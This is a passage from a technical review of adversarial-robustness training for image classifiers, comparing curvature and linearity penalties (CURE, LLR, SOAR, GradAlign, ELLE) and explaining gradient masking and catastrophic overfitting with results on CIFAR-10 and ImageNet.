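The two best-known penalties of this kind, CURE and LLR, survive strong attacks. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, AutoAttack leaves CURE networks with 34% to 39% accuracy and an LLR network with 53%, all within 3 points of the originally reported figures. But with a later penalty that combines slope and curvature, accuracy fell from 56% under PGD to at most 18% under a targeted attack.

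The methods differ mainly in where they measure the loss. CURE compares the gradients at two points a short step apart, while LLR searches the whole perturbation ball for the point where the linear approximation has the largest error.

### From the Hessian to two gradients

CURE, short for curvature regularization, is meant to make all the eigenvalues of the Hessian H small. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore penalize the sum of their squares. Computing H directly would take more than nine million second derivatives for each CIFAR-10 image, so they use an identity that needs only products of H with a vector:

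Σ λᵢ² = E ‖Hz‖²

Here λᵢ are the eigenvalues, z is a random vector with independent standard normal entries, and E is the average over z. The identity holds because Hz has the components λᵢzᵢ along the eigenvectors of H, and the square of each zᵢ averages 1. Replacing Hz with the finite difference from the earlier section on flatness gives

E ‖ g(x + hz) − g(x) ‖² / h²

Averaging over random directions would still need many gradient computations, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use only the sign of the gradient, as mentioned earlier, scaled so that the direction vector d has length 1. They expect high curvature in this direction, and only a few eigenvalues of an ordinary network are large. The gradient itself worked almost equally well. With 1/h² absorbed into the weight λ, the training objective becomes

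L(x) + λ · ‖ g(x + hd) − g(x) ‖²

The step length is h = 1.5, with pixel values from 0 to 255. Taken at face value, this changes each pixel value by 1.5/√3072, or 0.027 brightness levels, about 1/300 of the radius used in testing. If h applied to pixels scaled from 0 to 1, each value would change by 6.9 levels, most of the way to the edge of the ball. Anyone repeating the experiment should check which scale h uses, because it determines whether CURE measures the loss right next to the image or across much of the ball.

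CURE starts from an ordinary trained network and fine-tunes it for 20 epochs, raising h gradually from zero over the first five. Each update needs two backward passes, compared with around ten for adversarial training against a strong attack.

### How CURE did in its original tests

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested CURE on CIFAR-10 with 20 steps of PGD at ε = 8/255. The figures are percentages of test images classified correctly. WideResNet is a larger network than ResNet-18.

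| Network and test | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9 | 81.2 | 79.4 |
| ResNet-18, PGD | 0.0 | 36.3 | 43.7 |
| WideResNet, clean | 94.6 | 83.1 | 87.3 |
| WideResNet, PGD | 0.0 | 41.4 | 45.8 |

The CURE paper calls the method's robustness comparable to that of adversarial training, which is generous given gaps of 7.4 and 4.4 points. The gap was similar on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, where CURE kept 28.4% accuracy under ten steps of PGD at ε = 12/255, against a reported 33% for adversarial training. The paper suggests that adversarial training may control effects beyond second order, or that the λ and h used for CURE were not the best ones.

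They also looked for gradient masking. On the WideResNet, raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 40 or 100 lowered accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%. Under the gradient-free SPSA attack, accuracy was 44.5%. In an image-by-image comparison on 1,000 images, PGD and SPSA reached similar losses on nearly all of them, though SPSA did better on a few.

CURE penalizes curvature only along d, but it also flattened the loss in other directions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated the sum of squared eigenvalues from 100 random directions per image during fine-tuning, and it fell along with the penalized quantity. The trained networks evidently differ in this respect from the two-pixel ramp in the earlier section, where a penalty along d would not have flattened the loss in other directions.

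### Searching the ball for the worst point

The local linearity regularizer (LLR) doesn't fix the direction or the length of the step in advance. Qin and colleagues penalize γ(ε, x), the largest absolute linearization error in the ball, which they find by a search. The search starts at a random perturbation v, takes several gradient steps that increase the error

| L(x + v) − L(x) − v · g(x) |

and projects back into the ball after each step. Apart from a possible change of sign, the gradient of this error with respect to v is g(x + v) − g(x). This is the same kind of difference that CURE penalizes. CURE reduces its size at one fixed step, whereas LLR follows it to wherever the loss departs furthest from a straight line. The difference is zero at the clean image, so the search has to start somewhere else.

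If v* is the perturbation that the search finds, the objective is

L(x) + λ · γ(ε, x) + μ · | v* · g(x) |

The last term penalizes the change in loss that the clean gradient predicts along v*. Removing it lowered accuracy under the strongest attack from 51.1% to 49.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 47.0% to 41.3% on ImageNet. The term therefore helps in practice, although in theory a small γ should be enough because it already limits this slope for cross-entropy, as an earlier section explained.

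The CIFAR-10 attacks were unusually thorough. Qin and colleagues used the margin between logits as the attack loss instead of cross-entropy, with 200 steps and 20 random starts. Their strongest attack, called multi-targeted, repeats this for each of the nine wrong classes, for a total of 180 runs per image. The table gives results at ε = 8/255 for WideResNets that Qin and colleagues trained themselves. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalizes differences between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images.

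| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | Untargeted | Multi-targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 85.3 | 57.9 | 55.3 | 49.8 |
| TRADES | 88.1 | 53.0 | 51.7 | 50.5 |
| CURE | 84.5 | 49.4 | 47.7 | 45.5 |
| LLR | 86.3 | 56.4 | 55.0 | 52.8 |

Adversarial training looks best under the two weaker attacks but falls behind LLR and TRADES under the strongest. It loses 8 points between the weakest and the strongest attack, while LLR and CURE lose about 4. We would expect a smaller drop when the loss is nearly linear, because even a simple attack then comes close to the worst point.

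All four networks use softplus instead of ReLU because the LLR penalty assumes a smooth loss. This choice and a better learning-rate schedule account for part of the results. A published CURE network had 37.6% accuracy under the multi-targeted attack, and the version Qin and colleagues trained at the same size had 45.4%. With adversarial training, softplus gave 49.8% and ReLU 46.9%, but with TRADES the choice of activation made almost no difference. The fair comparison for LLR is therefore with the other softplus networks, and it leads adversarial training by 3 points and TRADES by about 2.

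### Reported and re-tested accuracy

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on an LLR network as well as the two CURE networks mentioned earlier. The table compares their results with the accuracy each original paper reported at 8/255, and also includes the PGD-trained network from the earlier section.

| Network | Reported | APGD-CE | Targeted APGD-DLR | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURE, ResNet-18 | 36.3 | 36.7 | 33.7 | 43.5 | 33.7 |
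| CURE, WideResNet | 41.4 | 41.7 | 38.5 | 47.7 | 38.5 |
| LLR, WideResNet | 52.8 | 55.7 | 52.9 | 60.0 | 52.8 |
| PGD training | 47.0 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 53.1 | 44.0 |

The two CURE networks lost 2.6 and 2.9 points of accuracy, about the same as the 3.0 points lost with PGD training. Most of the drop comes from the targeted attack with its better loss function. Square does 9 or 10 points worse than the best gradient-based attack on both CURE networks, so their gradients are useful to an attacker. This is good evidence that CURE provides real robustness, but less than adversarial training does.

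LLR was the only one of the 49 networks mentioned earlier whose accuracy did not fall under AutoAttack. The original attack on it used much more computation than AutoAttack, so the agreement between the two results mostly shows that Qin and colleagues had tested it properly. LLR is about as robust as networks trained with the better forms of adversarial training. In the same study, a TRADES network kept 53.1% accuracy at a very slightly smaller ε of 0.031.

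### ImageNet

LLR's clearest advantage was on ImageNet. At ε = 4/255, a ResNet-152 trained with LLR classified 72.7% of clean images correctly and 47.0% under attack. Adversarial training with 30 PGD steps gave 69.2% and 39.7%. LLR needed only two search steps, so training took 7 hours instead of 36 on the same 128 processors. Qin and colleagues tested on 1,000 images, enough that the 7-point gap under attack is unlikely to be due to chance.

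LLR's 47.0% accuracy on ImageNet is probably somewhat too high. Qin and colleagues omitted the multi-targeted attack there because running it against each of the 1,000 classes would have taken days. On CIFAR-10, that attack lowered LLR's accuracy by 2 points more than the untargeted attack did. The only ImageNet network that Croce and Hein tested in the max-norm was adversarially trained, and its accuracy fell from the reported 33.4% to 27.6%. But omitting the multi-targeted attack doesn't necessarily favor LLR over adversarial training, since adversarially trained networks lost more accuracy to it on CIFAR-10 than LLR did.

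LLR loses its advantage at a radius of 16/255, where it kept 6.1% accuracy under attack, compared with 6.3% for a published adversarially trained network. LLR's clean accuracy was also 13 points lower. Qin and colleagues argue that this radius is too large for a sensible test, because the attacks visibly erase objects from the image and add faint new ones.

### Is LLR still a penalty at the data point?

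Like gradient penalties, LLR uses the clean gradient. But it also evaluates the loss at points anywhere in the ball, chosen by a PGD-style search. In this respect it is closer to adversarial training, except that it searches for points where the clean gradient predicts the loss badly rather than points where the loss is high.

How thoroughly LLR searches is critical. Qin and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks using LLR with one or two search steps and no slope term, then used the same numbers of steps in adversarial training.

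| Training | Clean | Multi-targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, 1 step | 88.5 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, 2 steps | 76.6 | 0.0 |
| LLR, 1 step | 93.0 | 1.6 |
| LLR, 2 steps | 90.5 | 44.5 |

With one search step, LLR gives the network almost no robustness. With two, it gives about the robustness of ordinary PGD training, and γ on the test images is similar to that from 20-step adversarial training. Qin and colleagues stress that LLR needs fewer steps than adversarial training, and in their experiments adversarial training did fail at two steps and work at four. But LLR's failure at one step means that most of its success depends on finding bad points away from the image. (GradAlign and ELLE, covered in the next section, aim to prevent such failures in single-step training.) The saving in steps is less clear on CIFAR-10, where the best LLR networks used 10 or 15 search steps.

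The search also doesn't guarantee that the whole ball is safe. In the two-pixel example, the search can find the ramp only if it starts on it, because there is no slope to follow elsewhere. Training visits each image about a hundred times with a new random start, so it would often find this ramp and flatten it, but it would almost never find a ramp spread over all 3,072 pixel values. Softplus reduces this problem by giving the search a slight slope to follow.

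LLR's success is therefore evidence that flattening the loss across the ball can make a network robust, but not that flattening it at the training images is enough. CURE tests whether flattening at the training images is enough more directly, and its 38.5% accuracy under AutoAttack is remarkable if its step really was 1/300 of the radius.

### A penalty that hid its errors from PGD

Ma, Faghri and colleagues (2020), in *SOAR*, derived a penalty from both the slope and the curvature. Their second-order adversarial regularizer starts from the quadratic approximation

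L(x) + v · g(x) + ½ vᵀHv

and bounds its largest value in the perturbation ball. Finding the exact maximum over a max-norm ball is too hard, so they enclose it in a Euclidean ball with radius √3072 · 8/255 = 1.74. They then combine H and g(x) into one matrix and penalize an estimate of its size, calculated from the difference between two gradients along a random direction. The larger ball makes the bound loose. On a trained network, their attacks reached an average loss of 7 in the max-norm ball and 20 in the Euclidean ball.

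A more serious problem appeared when they evaluated the penalty at the clean image. For a classifier with two classes and a single layer of weights w, the gradient and the Hessian are

(f − y) · w  and  f(1 − f) · wwᵀ

where f is the predicted probability and y is the label, 0 or 1. As f approaches the correct label, both go to zero however large the weights are. The network can therefore eliminate the penalty by becoming very confident, just as it can with a gradient penalty.

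Ma and colleagues tried to avoid this by computing both the loss and the penalty at a point x′ where the network is less confident. To find x′, they move to a random nearby point and take one attack step of size ε/2, staying within ε/2 of the image. The table shows how much the choice of point mattered on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The transferred images came from an ordinary network, and the last column gives the average probability of the predicted class on clean images.

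| Where the penalty is evaluated | Clean | PGD | Transferred PGD | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the clean image | 91.7 | 89.2 | 2.9 | 99.99 |
| At a random nearby point | 91.7 | 90.8 | 9.2 | 99.98 |
| After one attack step | 88.0 | 56.1 | 79.3 | 97.71 |

When the penalty was evaluated at the clean image, PGD fooled the network on hardly any images, but adversarial examples transferred from an undefended network fooled it on nearly all of them. This is an unusually clear example of gradient masking. Evaluating the penalty at a random nearby point was not much better. Only evaluating it at a point reached by an attack step brought the network's accuracy on transferred examples close to its clean accuracy.

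That version of SOAR seemed to pass the usual tests. PGD lowered its accuracy only to 54.7% with 1,000 steps and to 54.2% with 50 restarts. SimBA, a gradient-free attack that uses the class probabilities, left accuracy at 68.6%. Ma and colleagues then ran the four attacks from AutoAttack separately. The next table compares SOAR with PGD training and with a first-order version of the penalty, all on the same small ResNet-10.

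| Training | PGD, 20 steps | APGD-CE | Targeted APGD-DLR | Targeted FAB | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 42.9 | 41.6 | 39.0 | 39.7 | 47.8 |
| First-order penalty | 32.3 | 31.2 | 27.6 | 27.9 | 35.9 |
| SOAR | 56.1 | 53.4 | 18.3 | 20.2 | 35.9 |

SOAR ranks first by a wide margin under PGD but last under the targeted attack. Adding curvature to the penalty raised apparent robustness by 24 points and lowered actual robustness by at least 9, which is a good reason not to judge any penalty by cross-entropy PGD alone. The Square attack, which uses no gradients, also found many more errors than the cross-entropy attack, a standard warning sign of gradient masking.

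In the Euclidean norm at a radius of 1.74, SOAR's accuracy fell from 56.9% under PGD to 1.0% under the targeted attack. SOAR did better at smaller radii. At 4/255 in the max-norm, its accuracy under the targeted attack was 52.6%, compared with 60.1% for PGD training.

Ma and colleagues offer three explanations: SOAR may overfit to attacks that use cross-entropy, it may mask gradients to some extent, or the quadratic approximation may be too inaccurate at 8/255. The first two are hard to separate, because a network that resists only cross-entropy attacks is masking the gradients those attacks use. The SOAR network's high confidence also suggests masking. It still averaged 97.7%, compared with 70.3% after PGD training, so training still rewarded overconfidence despite the attack step.

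The SOAR paper argues that its method is not a failed defense, because if gradient masking were the only protection, a good attack would reduce accuracy to zero. Some robustness does remain at 8/255, but part of it probably comes from calculating the loss at x′, which amounts to one-step adversarial training at half the radius.

Ma and colleagues also could not reproduce CURE's results with either the published code or their own, and they report that another group failed to reproduce LLR's. These failures cast doubt on how reliably the training methods work, but not on the tested networks. Croce and Hein used the original networks wherever they could, and Qin and colleagues trained CURE networks that were more robust than the original ones. SOAR itself gave no meaningful robustness on networks with batch normalization, a standard layer that rescales activations.

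### Lowering curvature everywhere

CURE, LLR and SOAR all measure the loss at or around training images. *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2022) instead limits curvature for every input through the network's design. The paper measures *normalized curvature*, which is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the Hessian divided by the length of the gradient (plus a small constant). Scaling the loss hardly changes this ratio, so a network can't lower it just by shrinking its output.

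They prove that the normalized curvature of a network is at most a weighted sum of the curvatures of its layers, with weights that depend on how steep the layers are. Linear layers have no curvature, so only the activations contribute. They replace each ReLU with

(1/β) · log( (1 + exp(βz)) / 2 )

which is softplus shifted so that it passes through zero. Its normalized curvature is at most β. Near β = 0 it becomes the straight line z/2, and for large β it approaches ReLU. The network learns β for each layer, and training penalizes the sum of these values along with the steepness of the batch normalization layers. This sum is simpler than the proven bound, whose products of slopes would grow exponentially with depth. A small penalty therefore encourages low curvature but doesn't certify a particular amount of robustness.

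The next table gives results on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, under PGD attacks in the Euclidean norm. The gradient norm and normalized curvature are averages over test images.

| Training | Gradient norm | Normalized curvature | Clean | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.7 | 271 | 77.4 | 37.6 | 16.1 |
| Low curvature | 22.0 | 70 | 77.2 | 39.7 | 17.7 |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 89 | 77.2 | 61.1 | 38.1 |
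| Low curvature and gradient penalty | 9.9 | 25 | 77.3 | 63.4 | 42.7 |
| CURE | 8.9 | 116 | 76.5 | 61.3 | 39.0 |
| Adversarial | 8.0 | 64 | 77.0 | 64.7 | 45.0 |

Cutting normalized curvature to about a quarter of its original value raised accuracy at ε = 0.2 by less than 2 points, while a gradient penalty raised it by 22. Low curvature is useful once the slope is also small. Also reducing curvature when using the gradient penalty raised accuracy by another 4.6 points with no loss of clean accuracy.

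CURE and the gradient penalty have almost the same results in this table. Both cut the gradient norm by more than half, and the gradient penalty lowered curvature more than CURE did. Because CURE also made the loss less steep, we can't tell from its success whether lower curvature or the smaller gradient was responsible. This complicates Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' conclusion that lower curvature is what makes adversarially trained networks robust, which they drew because penalizing curvature alone had a similar effect.

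These results come from very small perturbations, whereas Croce and Hein used a Euclidean radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. Curvature matters more at larger distances, so the experiment probably understates its importance at 8/255. The adversarial training was also weak, with only three PGD steps at a radius of 0.1. Srinivas and colleagues' claim that their combined method matches adversarial training is fair only under those conditions.

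In their measurements, the gradient penalty also had an effect away from the training points, more than halving the gradient on test images. But even with the penalty, the networks' gradients and Hessians were more than ten times larger on test images than on training images, so measuring only on training images would make a network look far flatter than it is. Normalized curvature was almost the same on both.

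Limiting curvature by design also took relatively little training time. An epoch took about 100 seconds with ordinary training, 160 with the low-curvature design, 270 with the gradient penalty and 350 with both. CURE and adversarial training each took about 500. CURE's speed advantage therefore depends on needing only a short fine-tuning run and on being compared with adversarial training that uses many steps.

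### Curvature penalties in 2025 and 2026

Some recent work uses curvature penalties for purposes other than resisting attacks. In *The Curvature Rate λ*, Poschl (2025) measures how fast the size of a network's derivatives grows from one order to the next, and penalizes that growth. On MNIST and a small artificial dataset, the penalty gave flatter networks with better-calibrated confidence, at about the same accuracy as an established method that flattens the loss with respect to the weights. As SOAR shows, such flatness is not evidence of robustness unless the network is also tested against attacks.

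*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) aims to keep attributions, the scores for how much each pixel contributed to a decision, stable. In its experiments, explicit penalties on curvature made training about four times slower. It relies instead on ordinary training's tendency to limit curvature with respect to the weights, which it links mathematically to curvature with respect to the input.

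## Can a penalty prevent the gradient masking caused by single-step training?

Several penalties prevent gradient masking. Training on FGSM images can bend a network's loss so sharply that a single gradient step no longer finds the network's errors. GradAlign and ELLE keep the loss nearly linear during this training. A gradient penalty on clean images can also replace the FGSM images. Researchers still disagree about what causes the masking and whether preventing it requires a penalty.

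### How FGSM training rewards a misleading gradient

FGSM training minimizes the loss at the image that FGSM produces. The network's weights determine both the loss at that image and, through the gradient, which image FGSM produces. Training can therefore lower the loss by making the network robust, or by changing the gradient so that FGSM produces a harmless image. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, call the second outcome a degenerate minimum. It satisfies the training objective just as well, but the network is still easy to fool.

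Suppose that the loss at an image is 0.1. As one pixel gets brighter, the loss rises linearly to 1.1 at a change of 0.01, then falls linearly back to 0.1 at a change of 0.03. The slope at the clean image is 100, so with ε = 0.03 the linear approximation predicts a loss of 3.1. FGSM takes the full step to 0.03, where the loss is only 0.1, so training has nothing to correct. PGD with steps of 0.008 reaches a loss of 0.9 on its first step, which means the image is misclassified if there are two classes.

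FGSM training differs from an L1 gradient penalty only by the linearization error. In the example, the loss at the FGSM image is the clean loss of 0.1, plus the rise of 3.0 that the gradient predicts, plus a linearization error of −3.0. The FGSM loss can therefore stay low even when the gradient is huge, as long as a negative linearization error cancels the predicted rise. A gradient penalty with λ = ε leaves out the linearization error, so its objective for this image is 3.1, and training reduces the gradient.

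Tramèr and colleagues found this kind of masking in an Inception v3 network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on ImageNet with a one-step attack. The cosine between its one-step and multi-step perturbations was 0.02, compared with 0.13 for an ordinary Inception v3. Its average gradient norm was 0.17, compared with 0.10 for the ordinary network, so the masking did not come from a flat loss. The network misclassified 26.6% of one-step adversarial images made with its own gradients and 36.3% of those transferred from an undefended Inception v4.

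### Catastrophic overfitting

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named the sudden form of this failure "catastrophic overfitting". They trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM images at ε = 8/255, and a PGD attack with 50 steps and 10 restarts reduced its accuracy to zero.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked the collapse during training. FGSM training worked well for about the first 22 epochs, and the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. They also measured *gradient alignment*, the average cosine between the gradients at the clean image and at a random point in the perturbation ball. It dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch.

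After the collapse, small perturbations fool the network more often than large ones, according to *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021). This fits the example above, where the loss peaks a third of the way to the edge of the ball. Catastrophic overfitting leaves a network that is not robust even on its training images, whereas in *robust overfitting*, robust accuracy stays high on training images and declines gradually on test images.

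Wong and colleagues found that starting FGSM from a random point in the ball was a remedy that took little extra computation. It raised accuracy under PGD from zero to 44.0%, and a slightly longer step of 10/255 raised it to 46.1%. But with a step of 16/255, accuracy was zero again. They suggested that a random start helps because training then covers a wider variety of perturbations.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by forcing every perturbation in ten-step PGD training onto a corner of the ball, as FGSM does. Accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so variety did not seem to matter. They argue that the random start works by making the perturbation shorter. For a step of size α and an image with d pixel values, the average Euclidean length of the perturbation is at most

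√d · √( ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/6ε )

With α = 1.25ε, this length is 0.89 · ε√d, about that of an FGSM step of 7/255. FGSM training with that shorter step and no random start gave 45.4% accuracy, against 45.6% with the random start. Both runs were stopped early if a collapse began. With α = 2ε, every random start ends up on a corner, so the perturbation has its full length, which explains why the step of 16/255 failed.

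A shorter step keeps FGSM within the region where the linear approximation is good, but gradient masking still occurs at larger ε. In their experiments, the random start worked up to ε = 9/255, and accuracy was zero at 10/255.

They also reproduced the collapse in a network with a single layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified pixel noise. Most of its ReLUs were off on a clean image, but a little random noise switched nearly half of them on, which changed the gradient completely. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse.

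### GradAlign

GradAlign adds a penalty on the angle between two gradients to FGSM training:

L(x_FGSM) + λ · [ 1 − cos( g(x), g(x + η) ) ]

Here η is a perturbation drawn uniformly at random from the ball. The penalty is 0 if the two gradients point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposed. In the one-pixel example, the slope changes sign beyond the peak, so a random point there gives the maximum penalty.

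If the gradient points in the same direction throughout the ball, FGSM finds the highest loss there. Moving from any other point in the ball to the FGSM corner changes each pixel only in the direction that raises the loss. This holds even if the gradient's length varies, so the loss need not be exactly linear, and GradAlign can ignore the length.

Random points can detect the bending in networks that collapse because these networks bend in nearly every direction, as the drop in alignment at those points shows. Random points would miss a bend confined to one direction. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tried the FGSM image as the second point and found no substantial difference.

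The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18, with the same radius in training and testing. The figures are percentages of test images classified correctly, averaged over five training runs, and the attack is PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts. Two rows show FGSM training with the gradient penalty or CURE instead of GradAlign.

| Training | Clean, 8/255 | PGD, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | PGD, 16/255 |
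|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.2 | 0.0 | 73.8 | 0.0 |
| FGSM, random start | 84.3 | 45.1 | 72.2 | 0.0 |
| FGSM and gradient penalty | 77.5 | 46.7 | 56.4 | 13.6 |
| FGSM and CURE | 80.2 | 47.3 | 62.4 | 25.4 |
| FGSM and GradAlign | 81.0 | 47.6 | 58.5 | 28.9 |
| PGD, 2 steps | 82.2 | 48.4 | 68.7 | 9.9 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 81.9 | 50.0 | 60.3 | 33.2 |

At 8/255, all three penalties prevent the collapse, including the ordinary squared gradient penalty. At 16/255, the gradient penalty is unreliable, with a standard deviation of 11 points between runs, while CURE and GradAlign give consistent results. Two-step PGD training also becomes unreliable at this radius, so the problem is not limited to FGSM. GradAlign shows no collapse even at 32/255, but at that radius the network classifies only 23% of clean images correctly.

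GradAlign also prevented the collapse on SVHN, but it fell further behind ten-step PGD training there. At 8/255, accuracy was 42.1% with GradAlign and 52.1% with PGD training. On ImageNet at 2/255 and 4/255, plain FGSM training did not collapse, and GradAlign made almost no difference.

The GradAlign network had 44.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, about 3 points lower than under PGD. A gap of this size is normal for adversarially trained networks and does not suggest gradient masking.

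Training with GradAlign but without FGSM images did not make the network significantly more robust. This is expected, because a loss that rises steeply in a straight line has no GradAlign penalty. The robustness comes from the FGSM images, and GradAlign keeps them close to the worst case.

The penalty contains input gradients, so updating the weights requires double backpropagation. Training takes about three times as long as plain FGSM training, which cancels much of FGSM's time savings over multi-step PGD.

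### ELLE

Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, avoid this cost by measuring linearity from losses alone. Their method, ELLE, draws two random points x_a and x_b from the ball around a training image, and a random number α between 0 and 1. It then takes the point on the line between them

x_c = (1 − α) · x_a + α · x_b

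and penalizes the squared difference between the loss there and the value a straight line would give:

( L(x_c) − (1 − α) · L(x_a) − α · L(x_b) )²

In the one-pixel example, if x_a is the clean image, x_b changes the pixel by 0.03 and α = 1/3, the straight line gives a loss of 0.1 at x_c. The actual loss there is 1.1, so the penalty is 1.

The penalty contains three losses and no input gradients, so ordinary backpropagation is enough to update the weights. For a smooth loss, the difference before squaring is, up to sign, approximately α(1 − α)/2 times the second derivative along x_a − x_b. ELLE therefore penalizes curvature without computing second derivatives. Because the points are a finite distance apart, it can also detect the kinks of a ReLU network.

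A variant called ELLE-A applies the penalty only when it seems necessary. Its weight starts at zero, jumps to its maximum whenever the linearity error is more than two standard deviations above its past average, and then decays. The error can serve as a trigger because it rises suddenly when catastrophic overfitting begins.

The next table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, from Abad Rocamora and colleagues' own training runs.

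| Training | Clean, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradAlign | 80.5 | 44.7 | 44.4 | 17.5 |
| ELLE | 80.1 | 42.8 | 59.7 | 18.3 |
| ELLE-A | 79.8 | 44.3 | 59.2 | 18.0 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 79.1 | 47.0 | 59.6 | 24.8 |

ELLE and ELLE-A improve on earlier linearity penalties in training time, which they cut by more than half, but not in robustness. At 8/255, ELLE-A was about as robust as GradAlign. At 16/255, the two ELLE methods seem slightly ahead, but the GradAlign runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 15 points in clean accuracy. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own GradAlign networks kept 20.6% accuracy under AutoAttack at 16/255, more than either version of ELLE.

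That 20.6% is 8 points below the same networks' accuracy under PGD, more likely because the PGD test is too weak at 16/255 than because of masking. Ten-step PGD training shows a similar gap, with 33.2% under PGD in the first study and 24.8% under AutoAttack in the second. Under AutoAttack, PGD training still gives clearly higher accuracy than every single-step method in the table.

ELLE can also stabilize other single-step methods. Adding it to N-FGSM, which adds stronger random noise to the image before the FGSM step, raised accuracy under AutoAttack at 12/255 from 21.2% to 26.4%.

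### A gradient penalty in place of FGSM images

In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024), Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba compared FGSM training with an L1 gradient penalty that uses only clean images. They trained a Swin Transformer, an image network with smooth activations, on ImageNet for 100 epochs and tested it at ε = 4/255.

FGSM training collapsed after epoch 43, despite a random start. At epoch 57, the network classified 52% of images correctly under FGSM but only 9.78% under PGD with 100 steps. Training with the gradient penalty did not collapse. Just before its collapse, the FGSM network was 0.8 points less accurate than the penalized network under ten-step PGD, so stopping early would not have given FGSM training an advantage.

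The penalized network's final accuracy was 54% under PGD with 100 steps and 51.6% under AutoAttack. It was 63.6% on adversarial images transferred from a PGD-trained network. The network's own gradients were therefore useful to an attacker, and AutoAttack, the stronger test, found few additional errors. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues count five passes through the network per update with the penalty, only one more than FGSM training, while three-step PGD training takes eight.

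Here the network trained on FGSM attack images masks its gradients, but the one trained with a penalty does not. This differs from the view of critics who, in 2016, classified gradient penalties as a form of gradient masking. The one-pixel example suggests that the two networks differ because only FGSM training lets a linearization error cancel a large gradient.

This comparison covers only one type of network on one dataset. It does not show that penalties in general avoid gradient masking, since SOAR's combined penalty on slope and curvature produced masking.

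### Is a penalty necessary?

The success of GradAlign and ELLE does not prove that a loss of linearity causes catastrophic overfitting. *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (2021) concludes from experiments on a simple network that high local linearity may be enough to prevent catastrophic overfitting but is not necessary.

Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, reached a similar result by simplifying GradAlign. They first aligned the logits instead of the gradients, which halved the training time and improved performance. They then removed the alignment and kept only the random noise on the image, and report that this also prevented the collapse. But noise may not be enough at large radii or over long training runs, where Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that N-FGSM, which also relies on noise, still collapses.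 They call this *delayed* catastrophic overfitting, so a method's success at 8/255 in 30 epochs is weak evidence that it has solved the problem.

Other methods adjust the size of the attack step. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) divided the CIFAR-10 training images into groups by gradient norm and trained on each group separately. As the step grew, training collapsed first on the groups with large gradients. This may be another reason an ordinary gradient penalty helps at 8/255, since it shrinks the gradients that seem to cause the collapse. *SORA* (2026) still lists random noise, adaptive steps and regularization as separate kinds of remedy, and none has replaced the others.

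Recent explanations also involve factors other than the shape of the loss. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsed network has almost completely lost the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular pattern in the input, with the FGSM perturbation as the trigger. This would help explain why some collapsed networks classify FGSM images better than clean ones, since FGSM uses the true label to compute the perturbation and can leave a trace of that label in the image.

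Lost features could be a result of the collapse rather than its cause. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that shortly before the collapse, the one-step attack starts to lower the loss on a few training images instead of raising it. A penalty aimed at these images prevented the collapse with almost no extra computation. This result supports the idea that a misleading gradient step is the root cause of the collapse. It also suggests that training may need to correct only the few images where the step already fails, without straightening the loss around every training image.

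## Why do gradient penalties work on smooth networks and fail on ReLU networks?

The most likely reason gradient penalties fail on ReLU networks is that training with them requires the second derivative of each activation function, and for ReLU the software returns zero. On an ImageNet network with smooth activations, training with a gradient penalty on clean images alone reached 92% of the robust accuracy of PGD training. In a comparison between versions of one network, the penalty worked on the smooth versions, but the ReLU version lost most of its clean accuracy.

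### A penalty on clean images only

The ImageNet experiments by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used the L1 norm of the gradient, computed by double backpropagation. Their training objective was

0.8 · L(x) + 1.2 · (ε/σ) · ‖g(x)‖₁

with ε = 4/255. ImageNet software usually divides the pixel values by their standard deviation, here σ = 0.225, before they enter the network, so ε/σ is the attacker's budget on the network's own scale. With equal weights, the objective would be proportional to the first-order estimate of the worst loss in the ball. The weights 0.8 and 1.2 penalize the gradient 1.5 times as heavily, as if ε were 6/255.

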